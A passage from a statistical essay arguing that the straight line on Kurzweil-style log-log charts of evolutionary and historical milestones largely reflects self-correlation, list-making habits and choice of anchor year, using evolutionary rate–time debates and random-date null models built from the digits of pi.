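| Boyer | 20 | 7.9 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Barrow and Silk | 22 | 2.6 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| *From Lucy to Language* | 13 | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

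Sagan's list scores 0.98 and the list of human species scores zero, although the points in both lie equally far from their lines. Sagan's calendar spans seven and a half decades, so its runs of equal gaps lower the slope only to 0.95. The species list is so short that its points occupy a band 1.3 decades high, which is more than the length of the axis. The formula 1.5 · H/L then allows the slope to differ from one by as much as 1.6, so the line can be flat. The gaps between species range from 100,000 to 1.1 million years and show no tendency to shrink towards the present.

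A steady stretch near the present worsens the fit far less when the rest of the list is long. Technology Liberation Front suggests that the pace of invention may have been roughly constant since the industrial revolution, with a major invention every 15 to 20 years. Suppose that the Modis list stayed as it is up to the industrial revolution, 225 years ago, and then had one invention every 15 years. Its most recent points would lie flat over almost a factor of ten on the time axis, and the industrial revolution would fall below its expected place by a factor of about eight. The fitted line would still have a slope of 1.08 and an R-squared of 0.99, even though the pace of invention had not accelerated in the last 225 years.

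## What happens when a difference is plotted against one of its own terms

The gap after an event is T, the event's time before present, minus the next event's time before present. T therefore appears on both axes of Kurzweil's chart, so no point can lie above the diagonal and the axes have a built-in correlation. Statisticians have warned about such correlations since the 1890s.

### Two dice

Suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die many times and plots red minus blue against red. The points rise from left to right, even though the dice do not affect each other. The blue die averages 3.5, so the difference averages 2.5 when the red die shows six and −2.5 when it shows one. The correlation coefficient between the difference and the red roll is 0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1 where unrelated quantities have a coefficient of 0.

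Any two independent quantities X and Y with the same variance V give this number. The covariance of X − Y with X is V, since Y is unrelated to X and contributes nothing. The variance of X − Y is 2V, since the variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities are subtracted. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square roots of the two variances:

V / (√(2V) · √V) = 1/√2 = 0.71.

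The correlation is higher if X is more spread out than Y. It reaches 0.995 when the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of X is ten times that of Y, even though X and Y are unrelated.

*Beware of spurious self-correlations!* (Kenney, 1982) described this problem for hydrologists. It can arise whenever the two quantities in a regression share a term, whether they are sums, differences, ratios or products. Under certain conditions, even random numbers give a perfect correlation. The effect is strongest when the shared term varies much more than the others, and log-log plots strengthen it for ratios and products.

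Unlike the dice, neighbouring dates on a list of events are not independent, because each date limits the next. The gap on Kurzweil's chart is better treated as the time before the present, T, multiplied by the gap fraction, which is the gap divided by T. On the Modis list, the base-10 logarithm of T has a standard deviation of about 2.4, and that of the gap fraction about 0.09. On this logarithmic scale, T, which appears on both axes, varies about 26 times as much as the gap fraction, which is the situation Kenney warned about.

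A shared term does not always give a line of slope one. Equally spaced events give a flat line even though T is on both axes, because the gap fraction is then inversely proportional to T and the two cancel. The warning applies when the gap fraction is unrelated to T.

### Bones and blood pressure

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 with a story about bones, retold in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024). A biologist measures the thigh bone, shin bone and upper arm bone of many skeletons, and divides the two leg measurements by the arm measurement to allow for body size. The biologist expects a high correlation between the two ratios to confirm that the bones are sorted correctly, but the ratios are still correlated after an imp has shuffled the bones between skeletons.

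The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the size of the effect for bones grouped in threes at random. A ratio's percentage deviation from its average is roughly the numerator's minus the denominator's. Both ratios contain the deviation of the same arm bone, so if all three bones vary equally, half of each ratio's variance is shared, and the correlation is 0.5. In the dice example, one axis is the shared term itself, which raises the correlation to 0.71.

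Medicine has a closer parallel to the event chart. Doctors often ask whether patients with the highest blood pressure improve most under treatment, and plot the fall in pressure against the first reading. Readings fluctuate, so an unusually high one tends to be followed by a lower one even if the treatment does nothing. The medical statistician P. D. Oldham pointed this out in 1962 and proposed plotting the change against the average of the two readings. When both readings have the same variance, their difference and average are uncorrelated, so only a real effect should produce a trend.

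Oldham's remedy, which plots the difference against the average of the two terms, does not flatten the event chart. On the halving list, the gap is T/2 and the average of the two dates is 3T/4, so the gap is always two-thirds of the average and the slope on log-log axes is still one. The average of two neighbouring dates also ranges over nine powers of ten, and the gap grows with it.

*Dealing with 'the spectre of "spurious" correlations'* (2022) reports that researchers in all disciplines of biology and ecology still run regressions on mathematically dependent variables, including regressions of a part against the whole that contains it. The event chart also plots a part against its whole, because an event's time before the present is the gap to the next event plus that next event's time before the present. The article proposes a randomisation test, which measures how often chance alone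 would produce the observed correlation.

### Evolution that seems to run faster over short intervals

Biologists have argued for four decades about a plot that resembles the event chart, showing rates of evolution against the time over which they were measured. They calculate each rate by dividing the amount a species changed by the time it took. One unit is the darwin, a change by a factor of e per million years. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich collected 521 such rates and found that they fell steeply as the interval grew from a few years or centuries to the millions of years between fossils.

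Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, replied in 1984 that the curve was an artefact, partly of mathematics and partly of psychology. To see the mathematical part, suppose that body size always changes by about ten per cent, whatever the interval. The rate is then about 1,000 darwins over a hundred years and about 0.1 over a million years. The interval is ten thousand times as long and the rate ten thousand times lower, so the slope on a log-log plot is minus one.

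The psychological part, which O'Meara and Beaulieu also describe, is how people choose which changes to measure. Over short periods, researchers study only cases where they expect a detectable change, and over long periods they compare only things that are similar enough, such as the lengths of two dinosaurs but not of a dinosaur and a tree. These choices narrow the range of changes in the data, and when the numerator hardly varies, the rate depends mostly on the time in the denominator.

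De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, put the problem into one line of algebra. The logarithm of the rate is the logarithm of the change minus the logarithm of the interval, so

slope of rate against interval = slope of change against interval − 1,

with all quantities in logarithms. If the amount of change has nothing to do with the interval, the slope is −1. It can be positive only if change accumulates faster than in proportion to time, which few models of evolution predict for long periods. The event chart has the same structure, with a plus sign: its slope is one plus the slope of the gap fraction against T.

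De Lisle and Svensson then fitted a line to each of six published datasets. The last column of the table shows each slope plus one, which is the rate at which change itself grows with the interval.

| Data | Records | Slope of rate against interval (95% confidence interval) | Implied slope of change against interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | 5,392 | −1.02 (−1.03 to −1.01) | −0.02 |
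| Sexually selected traits in wild animals | 23 | −1.31 (−1.83 to −0.79) | −0.31 |
| Diversity of fossil lineages | 90 | −0.24 (−0.36 to −0.11) | 0.76 |
| Diversity in evolutionary trees | 114 | −0.53 (−0.68 to −0.39) | 0.47 |
| Diversity in a larger set of trees | 434 | −1.04 (−1.10 to −0.98) | −0.04 |
| Changes within one generation, mostly in fish | 302 | −0.83 (−1.08 to −0.58) | 0.17 |

The fish are the most telling case. Changes within a generation come from causes such as fishing, which removes some animals and leaves others, rather than from evolution between generations. The rates still fall in the usual way as the interval lengthens, with a slope not significantly different from −1.

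De Lisle and Svensson also report that differences in the spread of time intervals explain 99.5 per cent of the variation in the rate–time relationship across the six datasets. But the figure falls to 39 per cent without the body-size data, whose intervals have by far the widest spread, so the algebra and the fish are stronger evidence.

### Shuffling the changes

O'Meara and Beaulieu tried to explain the pattern with measurement error. A measured difference between two animals is the true difference plus an error, and the error does not depend on how much time separates them. An error of one millimetre adds a millimetre per year to the rate over one year, but only a millionth of that over a million years. Dividing errors of constant size by time gives a hyperbola, which dominates over short intervals, where the true change is small.

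They tested this on five sets of rates: two of changes in body form, and one each of DNA changes, the formation of new species and extinctions. To each set they fitted

rate = h/t + m·t + b,

where t is the interval, h sets the size of the hyperbola, m allows for a steady trend and b is a constant rate. The best fit had a positive h in all five sets.

They then shuffled their data, as Pearson's imp had done. They multiplied each rate by its time to recover the amount of change, randomly reassigned these amounts among the original times, and divided each amount by its new time. A change in water fleas over one summer could be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. They repeated the shuffle 100 times for each dataset, following a similar procedure that H. David Sheets and Charles Mitchell had published in 2001.

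The largest dataset had 5,886 measurements of body size. When O'Meara and Beaulieu fitted the formula to the real rates, it explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in them. When they fitted it to shuffled data instead, it still explained 85.6 per cent of the variation in the real rates on average, a statistically significant but tiny difference. In the DNA data the shuffled fits did substantially worse, so some of that pattern depends on the real relationship between change and time.

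As a control, O'Meara and Beaulieu simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees in which species multiplied at a constant rate and there was no measurement error. The rates stayed level, as expected, but shuffling the data produced a hyperbola because it broke the link between change and time. Shuffled data show the pattern that appears when this link is missing for any reason, so reproducing a hyperbola by shuffling does not prove that measurement error is the cause. Repeated measurements do suggest a lot of noise. For the 653 intervals with two or more body-size rates, the typical spread was 59 per cent of the average rate, although an unknown part of that spread is natural variation.

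### What may be real in the pattern

A lack of a link between change and time can be a fact about nature. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, uses the slope to identify the kind of evolution. If a trait changes in the same direction in every generation, the change grows in proportion to time and the slope is 0. If the direction is random in each generation, the change grows with the square root of time and the slope is −0.5. If the trait moves back and forth around a fixed value, the slope is −1.

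Gingerich applied this method to an experiment in which the geneticist Douglas Falconer bred laboratory mice for 23 generations. The slope was −0.24 for lines bred for large size, −0.15 for lines bred for small size, and −0.84 for control lines, which had no selection. The method could thus distinguish steady selection from no selection, even though all the rates have time in the denominator. Fossil data gave a slope of −1.02, close to the value for traits that stay around a fixed point.

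Gingerich's explanation is that evolution is fast from one generation to the next but confined to a narrow range. The largest living mammal, the blue whale, and one of the smallest, the least shrew, differ by only about a thousand steps of the size a species can take in one generation. Random steps would cover this range in about 65,000 generations, less than one per cent of the time modern mammals have existed. After that, a longer interval brings hardly any more change, so the low rates over long intervals reflect a real limit.

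Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, take a middle position. A shared term explains why the slope is −1 when change and time are unrelated, but not why they are unrelated, and many simple models of evolution predict that change should build up. According to Brett (2004), the ecologists Prairie and Bird had already argued in 1989 that critics exaggerated the problem of spurious correlation. Harmon and colleagues accept that a ratio can be worth plotting against its own denominator when the ratio has a meaning of its own, as a rate does. De Lisle and Svensson reply that very different processes can give the same slope. In their simulations, random drift and selection towards a randomly moving target both gave −0.5.

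Geologists have the same dispute about mud and sand, where the real part of the pattern is easier to see. Gingerich cites the geologist Peter Sadler, who showed in 1981 that sediment seems to build up more slowly the longer the period of measurement. Suppose a river leaves ten centimetres of mud in a one-day flood and then nothing for a century. The rate is 36.5 metres a year over the day and one millimetre a year over the century. Both figures are correct, and they differ because sediment arrives in bursts, with long pauses and erosion in between. Someone who compared a modern flood with an ancient rock layer might wrongly conclude that rivers now deposit sediment thousands of times faster than they used to.

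### How far the comparison with the event chart goes

The charts of evolution and of great events both have time on both axes and cover an enormous range. Korotayev's version, which plots the rate of events on the vertical axis, also falls with a slope close to −1, like the rates for body size. In both fields, people have taken the slope as a sign that things move faster now than in the past.

Harmon and colleagues considered that idea for evolution and found it unlikely, because fossils also show high rates over short intervals. A short interval 50 million years ago gives a high rate just as one today does, so the rate depends on the interval's length rather than its closeness to the present. The Modis list does not allow this check because its short gaps are all recent. Boyer's list has short gaps in the distant past, and they do not follow the rule that gaps shrink in proportion to T.

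Biologists can also avoid this problem by keeping the interval constant. O'Meara and Beaulieu mention a study that counted bird extinctions in moving 100-year windows and did not find the highest rate in the present. Counting the milestones on the Modis list in 100-million-year windows, however, still puts twenty in the most recent window and no more than one in any earlier window. Their crowding towards the present is therefore in the dates themselves and does not come from dividing by time.

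The two charts differ because an evolutionary rate has a measured quantity in its numerator, such as a difference in body size, and the measurement can be wrong. The gap between two milestones contains no such quantity, only the time between two events that somebody chose.

If the 26 gap fractions in the Modis list are shuffled at random while the times before present stay the same, the slope averages exactly one, and about two-thirds of the shuffles give a slope within 0.008 of that. The real slope of 0.994 is inside that range, so the gap fractions show no trend with age. In this form the event chart behaves like the body-size data.

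Shuffling the gaps themselves, in years, and adding them up backwards from the Internet to get new dates makes the line disappear, however. The six-billion-year gap lands at a random position, and every event before it is more than six billion years old. Short gaps that follow such events, like the one of 45 years, put points up to eight orders of magnitude below the diagonal. Since the line survives a shuffle of the ratios, choosing between the two tests amounts to deciding whether great events, in the absence of any law, would scatter evenly over powers of ten or over years.

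## Whether random events reproduce the line

Critics sometimes say that Kurzweil's chart would look the same whatever dates went into it. The blog post *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* criticises the chart's "random data points" because they include the personal computer but not aeroplanes, nuclear weapons or Moon landings. "Random" here means arbitrarily chosen. In statistics, random dates are drawn according to a stated rule, called a null model, and some null models reproduce the straight line while others do not.

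Nobody seems to have published a simulation of Kurzweil's chart. De Vries used algebra, and neither *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* nor Korotayev's articles compare their curves with random dates. The figures below are therefore new calculations, which a reader can repeat with a pocket calculator.

The decimals of π serve as the random numbers. In groups of four they run 1415, 9265, 3589, 7932 and so on, and a decimal point in front turns each group into a fraction u between 0 and 1. Twenty-seven groups give as many dates as the Modis list has. The same fractions can become dates in two ways:

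| Fraction u | Date if u is a share of ten billion years | Date if u is a share of the logarithmic timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1415 | 1.4 billion years ago | 104 years ago |
| 0.9265 | 9.3 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 0.3589 | 3.6 billion | 10,900 |
| 0.7932 | 7.9 billion | 119 million |
| 0.3846 | 3.8 billion | 18,900 |
| 0.2643 | 2.6 billion | 1,440 |
| 0.3832 | 3.8 billion | 18,300 |
| 0.7950 | 8.0 billion | 124 million |

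### Dates spread evenly over the years

Each date in the middle column is u times ten billion years, so every year since the Milky Way formed has the same chance of an event. Twenty-seven such dates divide the ten billion years into 28 gaps averaging 357 million years. Gaps near the present are as long, on average, as gaps near the beginning.

The fitted slope on a log-log plot is therefore close to zero. It averages about 0.14 over many draws, because the ceiling g = T still limits the gaps at the few youngest points. Single draws typically differ from that average by 0.3 in either direction. R-squared averages about 0.05. The 27 dates from π have a slope of 0.24 and an R-squared of 0.02.

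These dates also cover less than one and a half of the nine orders of magnitude on Kurzweil's chart. The youngest is 348 million years old, so all of human history is missing, and the odds against even one date falling in the last million years are about 370 to 1. An arbitrary list of dates won't reproduce the chart, because a list has to become denser towards the present to reach the right-hand side.

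### Dates spread evenly over powers of ten

The last column places u on a logarithmic timeline that runs from 5 years ago to ten billion years ago, the span of the Modis list. The formula is

T = 5 × 2,000,000,000^u,

which gives 5 years for u = 0 and ten billion years for u = 1. Each factor of ten in age now has the same chance of an event. This is de Vries's ruler, with events thrown at it blindly instead of set down at regular intervals.

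The π dates now run from 10 years ago to 2.6 billion years ago. Their slope is 1.02 and their R-squared is 0.976, which puts them between Boyer's list and Sagan's. Across random draws, the average slope is very close to one, most slopes fall within 0.07 of it, and R-squared averages about 0.97.

That value of R-squared follows from the spread of the gap fractions. If a list has one event, on average, for each factor of e (about 2.718) in age, the next event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the time left before the present, so the gap fraction is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The Modis list is slightly denser, with 27 dates over 21 such factors, which makes small fractions a little more common. The base-10 logarithm of the gap fraction then has a standard deviation of about 0.46, or a variance of 0.21. The base-10 logarithms of the times before present have a variance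 of about 6.5. With these variances, the formula Shalizi gives for R-squared comes to 6.5 / (6.5 + 0.21) = 0.97.

Most of the scatter comes from close pairs of dates. The dates 18,900 and 18,300 years ago are only about 560 years apart, so the older one lies 1.5 decades (powers of ten) below the diagonal, a noticeable 1.5 centimetres on a chart nine centimetres wide. The typical point is 0.44 decades from the line, a factor of 2.7.

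Kurzweil's axes therefore show a straight line of slope one, with an R-squared of 0.97, even when nothing links one event to the next. The combinatorial model in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* would also fit these dates, because its number of events rises evenly along a logarithmic timeline and the dates were drawn evenly along such a timeline.

### Steady events and a fading record

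Dates would scatter evenly over powers of ten if, for example, events happened at a steady rate and the chance of an event entering the list were proportional to 1/T, where T is its age. An event twice as old would then be half as likely to get in. There are ten times as many years between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 10 and 100, but an event in the older stretch has, on average, a tenth of the chance of being listed, so the two stretches end up with the same number of entries.

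Technology Liberation Front made this argument without calculations. Its author could name about a dozen events between the years 0 and 1000, and attributed the small number to ignorance of the period. Fossils are also lost over time. A discussion of dated evolutionary leaps in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) mentions a possible bias that the physicist Didier Sornette had raised privately, that more events may be missing from older parts of the record.

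A small case can be worked by hand. Let one event happen every year for a thousand years, and let someone remember an event of T years ago with probability 1/T. On average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 events survive, which is about 7.5. They need not be drawn one at a time, because of a convenient property of this rule. Given a remembered event n years ago, the chance that the next one is m years ago is the chance of remembering m, times the chance of forgetting every year in between:

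(1/m) × (m/(m+1)) × ((m+1)/(m+2)) × … × ((n−2)/(n−1)) = 1/(n−1).

The answer does not contain m, so all the later years are equally likely.

The oldest survivor is likewise equally likely to fall in any of the thousand years. The fraction 0.1415, from π, puts it 142 years ago. The next fraction, 0.9265, picks the 131st of the remaining 141 years, and later draws give 47, 37, 14, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Eight of the thousand events remain. Their slope is 0.78 and their R-squared is 0.76. The fit is rough because the points span less than two factors of ten. The gaps still shrink from decades to single years, even though the events came once a year throughout.

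To produce a chart the size of Kurzweil's, the rule requires 2.5 billion events, or one every four years for ten billion years. A list maker who includes every event from the last five years, one in ten from 50 years ago and one in 200 million from a billion years ago gets about 27 entries, and their plot has the same slope and R-squared as the plot of log-uniform dates.

A fading record can explain the whole line, however, only if "event" includes things that happen every few years. If great events happened only once in a million years, there would be 10,000 of them, and the list would stop about a million years ago because there would be no later ones to record. The fading must also follow 1/T. If the chance of inclusion fell as 1/√T, the density exponent would be one half, and so would the slope.

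### Striking out close neighbours

Someone compiling a real list would probably not keep two major events dated 18,900 and 18,300 years ago, but would treat them as one or drop the lesser. Modis grouped events deliberately. Each of his canonical milestones represents a cluster, and the one dated 100 years ago includes modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. Kurzweil likewise counts "telephone, electricity, radio" as one event. Technology Liberation Front objected that if these were counted as three events, about 15 years apart, the points would no longer fall on the line.

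To imitate this habit, the draw starts with more dates and then removes those that are too close together. Groups of decimal digits from π give 51 log-uniform dates. Going from the oldest to the youngest, a date is kept only if the last one kept is at least 1.5 times as old. For example, 119 million years ago is dropped because it is too close to 124 million, and 18,300 because it is too close to 18,900. The limit of 1.5 comes from the Modis list, where the closest neighbours, the first mammals and the first flowering plants, differ in age by a factor of 1.51.

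Removing 23 dates leaves 28. The line fitted to those 28 has a slope of 1.00 and an R-squared of 0.998, and the typical distance from the line falls to 0.11 decades, equivalent to a factor of 1.3.

| Dates | Number | Slope | R-squared | Typical distance from the line (decades) | Gap fractions below one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π, even over years | 27 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 25 of 26 |
| π, even over powers of ten | 27 | 1.02 | 0.976 | 0.44 | 12 of 26 |
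| π, even over powers of ten, close dates struck out | 28 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0 of 27 |
| Modis list | 27 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0 of 26 |
| Panov list | 20 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.08 | 0 of 19 |

(The Panov figures take the middle of each range of dates he gives and count back from 2000.)

Almost all of the improvement in R-squared from 0.976 to 0.998 comes from removing close pairs. A minimum ratio of 1.5 between neighbours keeps every gap fraction above one third, so every point lies within half a decade of the diagonal. The R-squared of 0.999 that impressed Korotayev in both lists is only slightly higher than the value obtained from the digits of π with this one rule.

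In 2002 Modis also noticed that periods in which the milestones crowd together alternate with periods in which they are roughly regularly spaced. He drew seven small S-curves through this alternation, one each for cosmic, geological, hominid and later phases. He said the curves only guide the eye, since there were too few points for a proper fit, but he took their agreement with the data as evidence of seven largely independent growth processes. Unequal steps produce this kind of alternation. If a flat stretch is a run in which each gap is longer than the one before, or less than 30 per cent shorter, the Modis list has six such stretches and the thinned list from π has eight.

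### How regular the real lists are

Chance alone does not explain the Modis and Panov lists. If the first and last milestones are fixed and the other 25 fall at random on the logarithmic timeline, about ten of the 26 gap fractions should be below one third and about eight should be between 0.4 and 0.7. The actual counts are zero and 22.

The probability of having no close neighbours has a simple formula. Let L be the length of the timeline in natural logarithms, d the smallest step between neighbours, and m the number of steps. All m steps are at least d with probability

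(1 − m·d/L)^(m − 1).

For the Modis list, m is 26, d is ln 1.51 = 0.413 and L is 21.4, so the probability is 0.499 to the power 25, or about one in 35 million. For the Panov list, whose gap fractions run from 0.39 to 0.82, the probability is about one in 73,000. These milestones are therefore not independent random dates, even log-uniform ones.

The steps between milestones are also regular in size. On a logarithmic time scale, they average 0.36 decades in the Modis list, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and 0.45 decades in the Panov list, with a standard deviation of 0.135. If the dates were independent, the standard deviation would be nearly as large as the average.

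Most of the lists Modis started from lack this regularity. The appendix to his 2002 article gives them before any merging, and the next table compares seven of them with what the same number of log-uniform dates would give over the same span.

| List | Gaps | Gap fractions below one third | Expected from random log-uniform dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| American Museum of Natural History | 19 | 8 | 7 |
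| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| University of Arizona website | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Boyer | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Jean Heidmann's book *Cosmic Odyssey* | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Modis's own 25 milestones | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| Modis canonical milestones | 26 | 0 | 10 |
| Panov | 19 | 0 | 6 |

(Entries for the present day drop out, because their date is zero.)

The six lists by other people have 69 close neighbours, where random dates would have about 59, so they are, if anything, more clustered than random dates. The museum's timeline puts the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, land plants and insects between 550 and 390 million years ago, with no gap fraction above 0.13 until the insects. *Britannica* puts amphibians, insects and reptiles within a span of 30 million years. Close neighbours are scarcer in the set Modis compiled himself after studying the other twelve, and the canonical milestones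 have none.

### Merging, or a real rhythm

Merging alone could produce this. The canonical milestones are the peaks of a histogram, and even in a histogram of pure noise, peaks cannot be adjacent, because two neighbouring buckets cannot both be higher than the buckets on either side. In a long row of unrelated random counts, peaks are three buckets apart on average and always at least two. If the buckets widen in proportion to age, as on a logarithmic timeline, this minimum distance in buckets becomes a minimum ratio between dates, as in the striking-out rule.

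The definition of a milestone has the same effect. Because Modis's measure of importance grows with the time until the next milestone, an event followed quickly by another is unimportant unless it added much complexity. Events that share a date count as one milestone with their importance added together. A list maker who wants milestones of equal importance will tend to merge close pairs or drop one of the two.

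Panov had no histogram, and his list is steadier still. A minimum ratio of 1.6, which is the smallest on his list, would leave steps with a standard deviation of about 0.23 decades, well above the actual 0.135. (The Modis figure, 0.16, is close to the 0.17 that a minimum ratio of 1.5 predicts, although it owes much to the last step, from the transistor to the Internet. Without that step it would be 0.10.)

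The straight line may come partly from the way the past is divided into named periods. More than half of Panov's twenty entries open or name a recognised period: the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the Neogene and Quaternary periods, the Chellean and Acheulean stone industries, the Middle Ages, and the modern period. Geologists and historians had already made these divisions, with shorter periods closer to the present. Panov's Russian sources and Modis's Western ones both use such divisions, though they have no titles in common. This is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have checked how accepted period boundaries are spaced, but the check would be easy.

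The other possibility is that great changes really are spaced apart. Modis built on punctuated equilibrium, the theory of the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould that evolution happens in short bursts between long periods of stability. If the living world needed time to settle after each upheaval, no two upheavals would occur close together. To fit the chart, the settling time would have to shrink along with T, from hundreds of millions of years to decades. The lumpy lists do not rule this out, because they mix great events with small ones, and averaging might remove the small ones and leave a real pattern in the spacing of the great ones.

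The palaeontologist Jean Chaline and other French researchers collected the dates of major evolutionary leaps in separate branches of the tree of life. They claimed that the dates follow a log-periodic law, in which each leap is closer to a critical date than the last by a fixed ratio. This is the fixed-fraction rule with a critical date fitted to each lineage instead of the present. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) plots seven cases, including rodents, horses, primates, two groups of dinosaurs and the echinoderms (starfish, sea urchins and their relatives). *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* gives an average ratio of 1.73, which makes the gap fraction about 0.42.

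The closest published work to a random null model for evolutionary dates comes from Chaline's group. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* reports that the group tested the dates of horses, primates and rodents with Student's t-statistics and with Monte Carlo tests, which compare the data with many randomly generated sets, and found very high significance. The critical date was near the present for North American horses (which died out ten thousand years ago), about two million years in the future for primates, and between 10 and 60 million years in the future for rodents. The review warns that the significance is meaningful only if the dates were settled independently of the mathematical analysis.

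The choice of random comparison matters as much as the independence of the dates. The thinned list from π would also fail a test against independent log-uniform dates, by an even wider margin than the Modis list, because it has no close pairs. Its regularity comes entirely from the rule that removed them. A highly significant result against independent dates could therefore reflect either a law of evolution or a reluctance to count two neighbouring fossils as two leaps. To distinguish the two, the random comparison would have to include that reluctance.

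In some cases the gaps between events lengthen with time. Leaps in echinoderm evolution become rarer, and the stages of human growth after conception spread out by a ratio of 1.71. A preference for recent events cannot cause a slowdown, but a list maker can space events logarithmically from the start of a process as easily as from the end. A description of human growth that names many stages in the first weeks and few in later childhood would give equal ratios when time is counted from conception. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* treats the dates as peaks in a continuous probability of events, much as Modis took the peaks of a histogram, so the spacing of the peaks still needs explaining.

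The AI survey *2006* (2007) describes another pattern and offers its exactness as evidence. It matches the main chapters of human history over 40,000 years to intervals that halve each time. The intervals are 80 years, which the survey takes as a human lifetime, multiplied by powers of two and counted back from about 2040. Ten dates, from 80 to 40,960 years before then, cover the period, and the survey allows each an error of not much more than 10 per cent.

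A window of 10 per cent either way covers 29 per cent of each doubling on a logarithmic timeline, so a single random event has a 29 per cent chance of landing in it. With three candidate events for each doubling, the chance that at least one fits is 64 per cent, and the chance of filling all ten windows is about 1 per cent. With ten candidates, the two chances rise to 97 and 72 per cent. The result therefore depends on how many events a historian could have chosen from in each period, and ten is a low estimate for the last few thousand years.

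## Moving the date called "now"

All of these charts count time back from a year their authors picked. Modis chose 2000, Korotayev's best fit to the same dates ends in 2029, and the survey *2006* counts its halving intervals from 2040. Several critics have argued that an observer in almost any century could have drawn the same line and found it ended in their own lifetime. If the critics are right, the line is not evidence that the present is special.

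Their arguments usually mix two experiments that give different results. The first moves the anchor date to an earlier year and drops later events from the existing list. In the second, a hypothetical historian living in that earlier year chooses the events.

### The same list seen from 1775

Moving the anchor date back by s years turns each time before present T into T − s. The gap after an event does not change, because it is the time between two fixed dates. On a log-log plot with older events to the right, each point keeps its height and slides left by

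log T − log(T − s) = −log(1 − s/T)

decades. An event twice as old as the shift slides by 0.30 decades, one ten times as old by 0.05, and one a hundred times as old by 0.004. At one centimetre per decade, 0.004 decades is less than a twentieth of a millimetre.

The year 1775 suits the Modis list because Modis dates the industrial revolution to exactly 225 years before 2000. The table leaves that milestone out because nobody in 1775 could have known its importance.

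| Milestone | T from 2000 | T from 1775 | Gap | Gap fraction from 2000 | Gap fraction from 1775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | 105,700 | 105,475 | 69,900 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 10,775 | 6,093 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 4,682 | 2,470 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Democracy, city-states | 2,437 | 2,212 | 997 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 1,215 | 901 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
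| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 314 | 0.58 | no successor yet |

Twenty-two of the original 26 points remain. Their fitted line has a slope of 1.00 and an R-squared of 0.998, so it is almost unchanged. But it stops at 1,215 years before the anchor date, whereas the original chart went down to 50 years.

Some such break is unavoidable. Suppose each gap is half the time remaining until 2000. An event x years before 1775 is x + 225 years before 2000, so the next event comes (x + 225)/2 years later. That event happens by 1775 only if (x + 225)/2 is at most x, so x must be at least 225. The line therefore breaks off about as many years before the new anchor date as the anchor date has moved, or earlier if the list is sparse there.

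The chart is empty below the break. The Modis list has about 2.8 milestones per decade (a factor of ten in time), and there are 2.5 decades between 314 years and one year before 1775. At that density, the list would have seven milestones in this stretch. A chart drawn from these events in 1775 would have shown a straight line through the distant past and nothing in the last three centuries.

### The same list seen from a later date

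A later anchor date shifts the points to the right, the most recent ones furthest. Measured from 2000, the milestone that groups DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy has a gap fraction of 0.90, the highest on the list, because its successor, the Internet, was only five years old. Measured from 2025, the same milestone is 75 years ago and its gap fraction falls to 0.60. Modern physics drops from 0.50 to 0.40, but the overall fit hardly changes.

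Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, still measures time before the present from 2000 in the shorter list for human history, which gives an impossible gap fraction of 5.6. Measuring from 2025 instead makes the Internet thirty years old and lowers the fraction to 0.93.

A much later anchor date distorts the line more. If nobody added anything to the 27 milestones before the year 3000, the four most recent points would be at 1,050, 1,100, 1,225 and 1,539 years, with gaps of 45, 50, 125 and 314. They would drop steeply from the end of the line, with a slope of about five. R-squared would still be 0.989, but a reader in 3000 could tell from the drop roughly when the list had ended.

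| Anchor date | Milestones already past | Points | Youngest point (years before the anchor date) | Slope | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | 19 | 18 | 14,200 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 1775 | 23 | 22 | 1,215 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 2000 | 27 | 26 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 2025, nothing added | 27 | 26 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 3000, nothing added | 27 | 26 | 1,050 | 1.08 | 0.989 |

The slope and R-squared are therefore poor guides to whether an author has chosen the right year, because most of the points are so old that changing the year by a few centuries doesn't visibly move them.

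### A list for 1906

A Technology Liberation Front blogger imagined making Kurzweil's chart in 1906 instead of 2006 and listed six inventions that would probably have been on it.

| Invention | Years before 1906 | Gap | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | 450 | 250 | 0.56 |
| Steam engine | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Railroad | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Telegraph | 70 | 40 | 0.57 |
| Telephone | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
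| Radio | 12 | none yet | |

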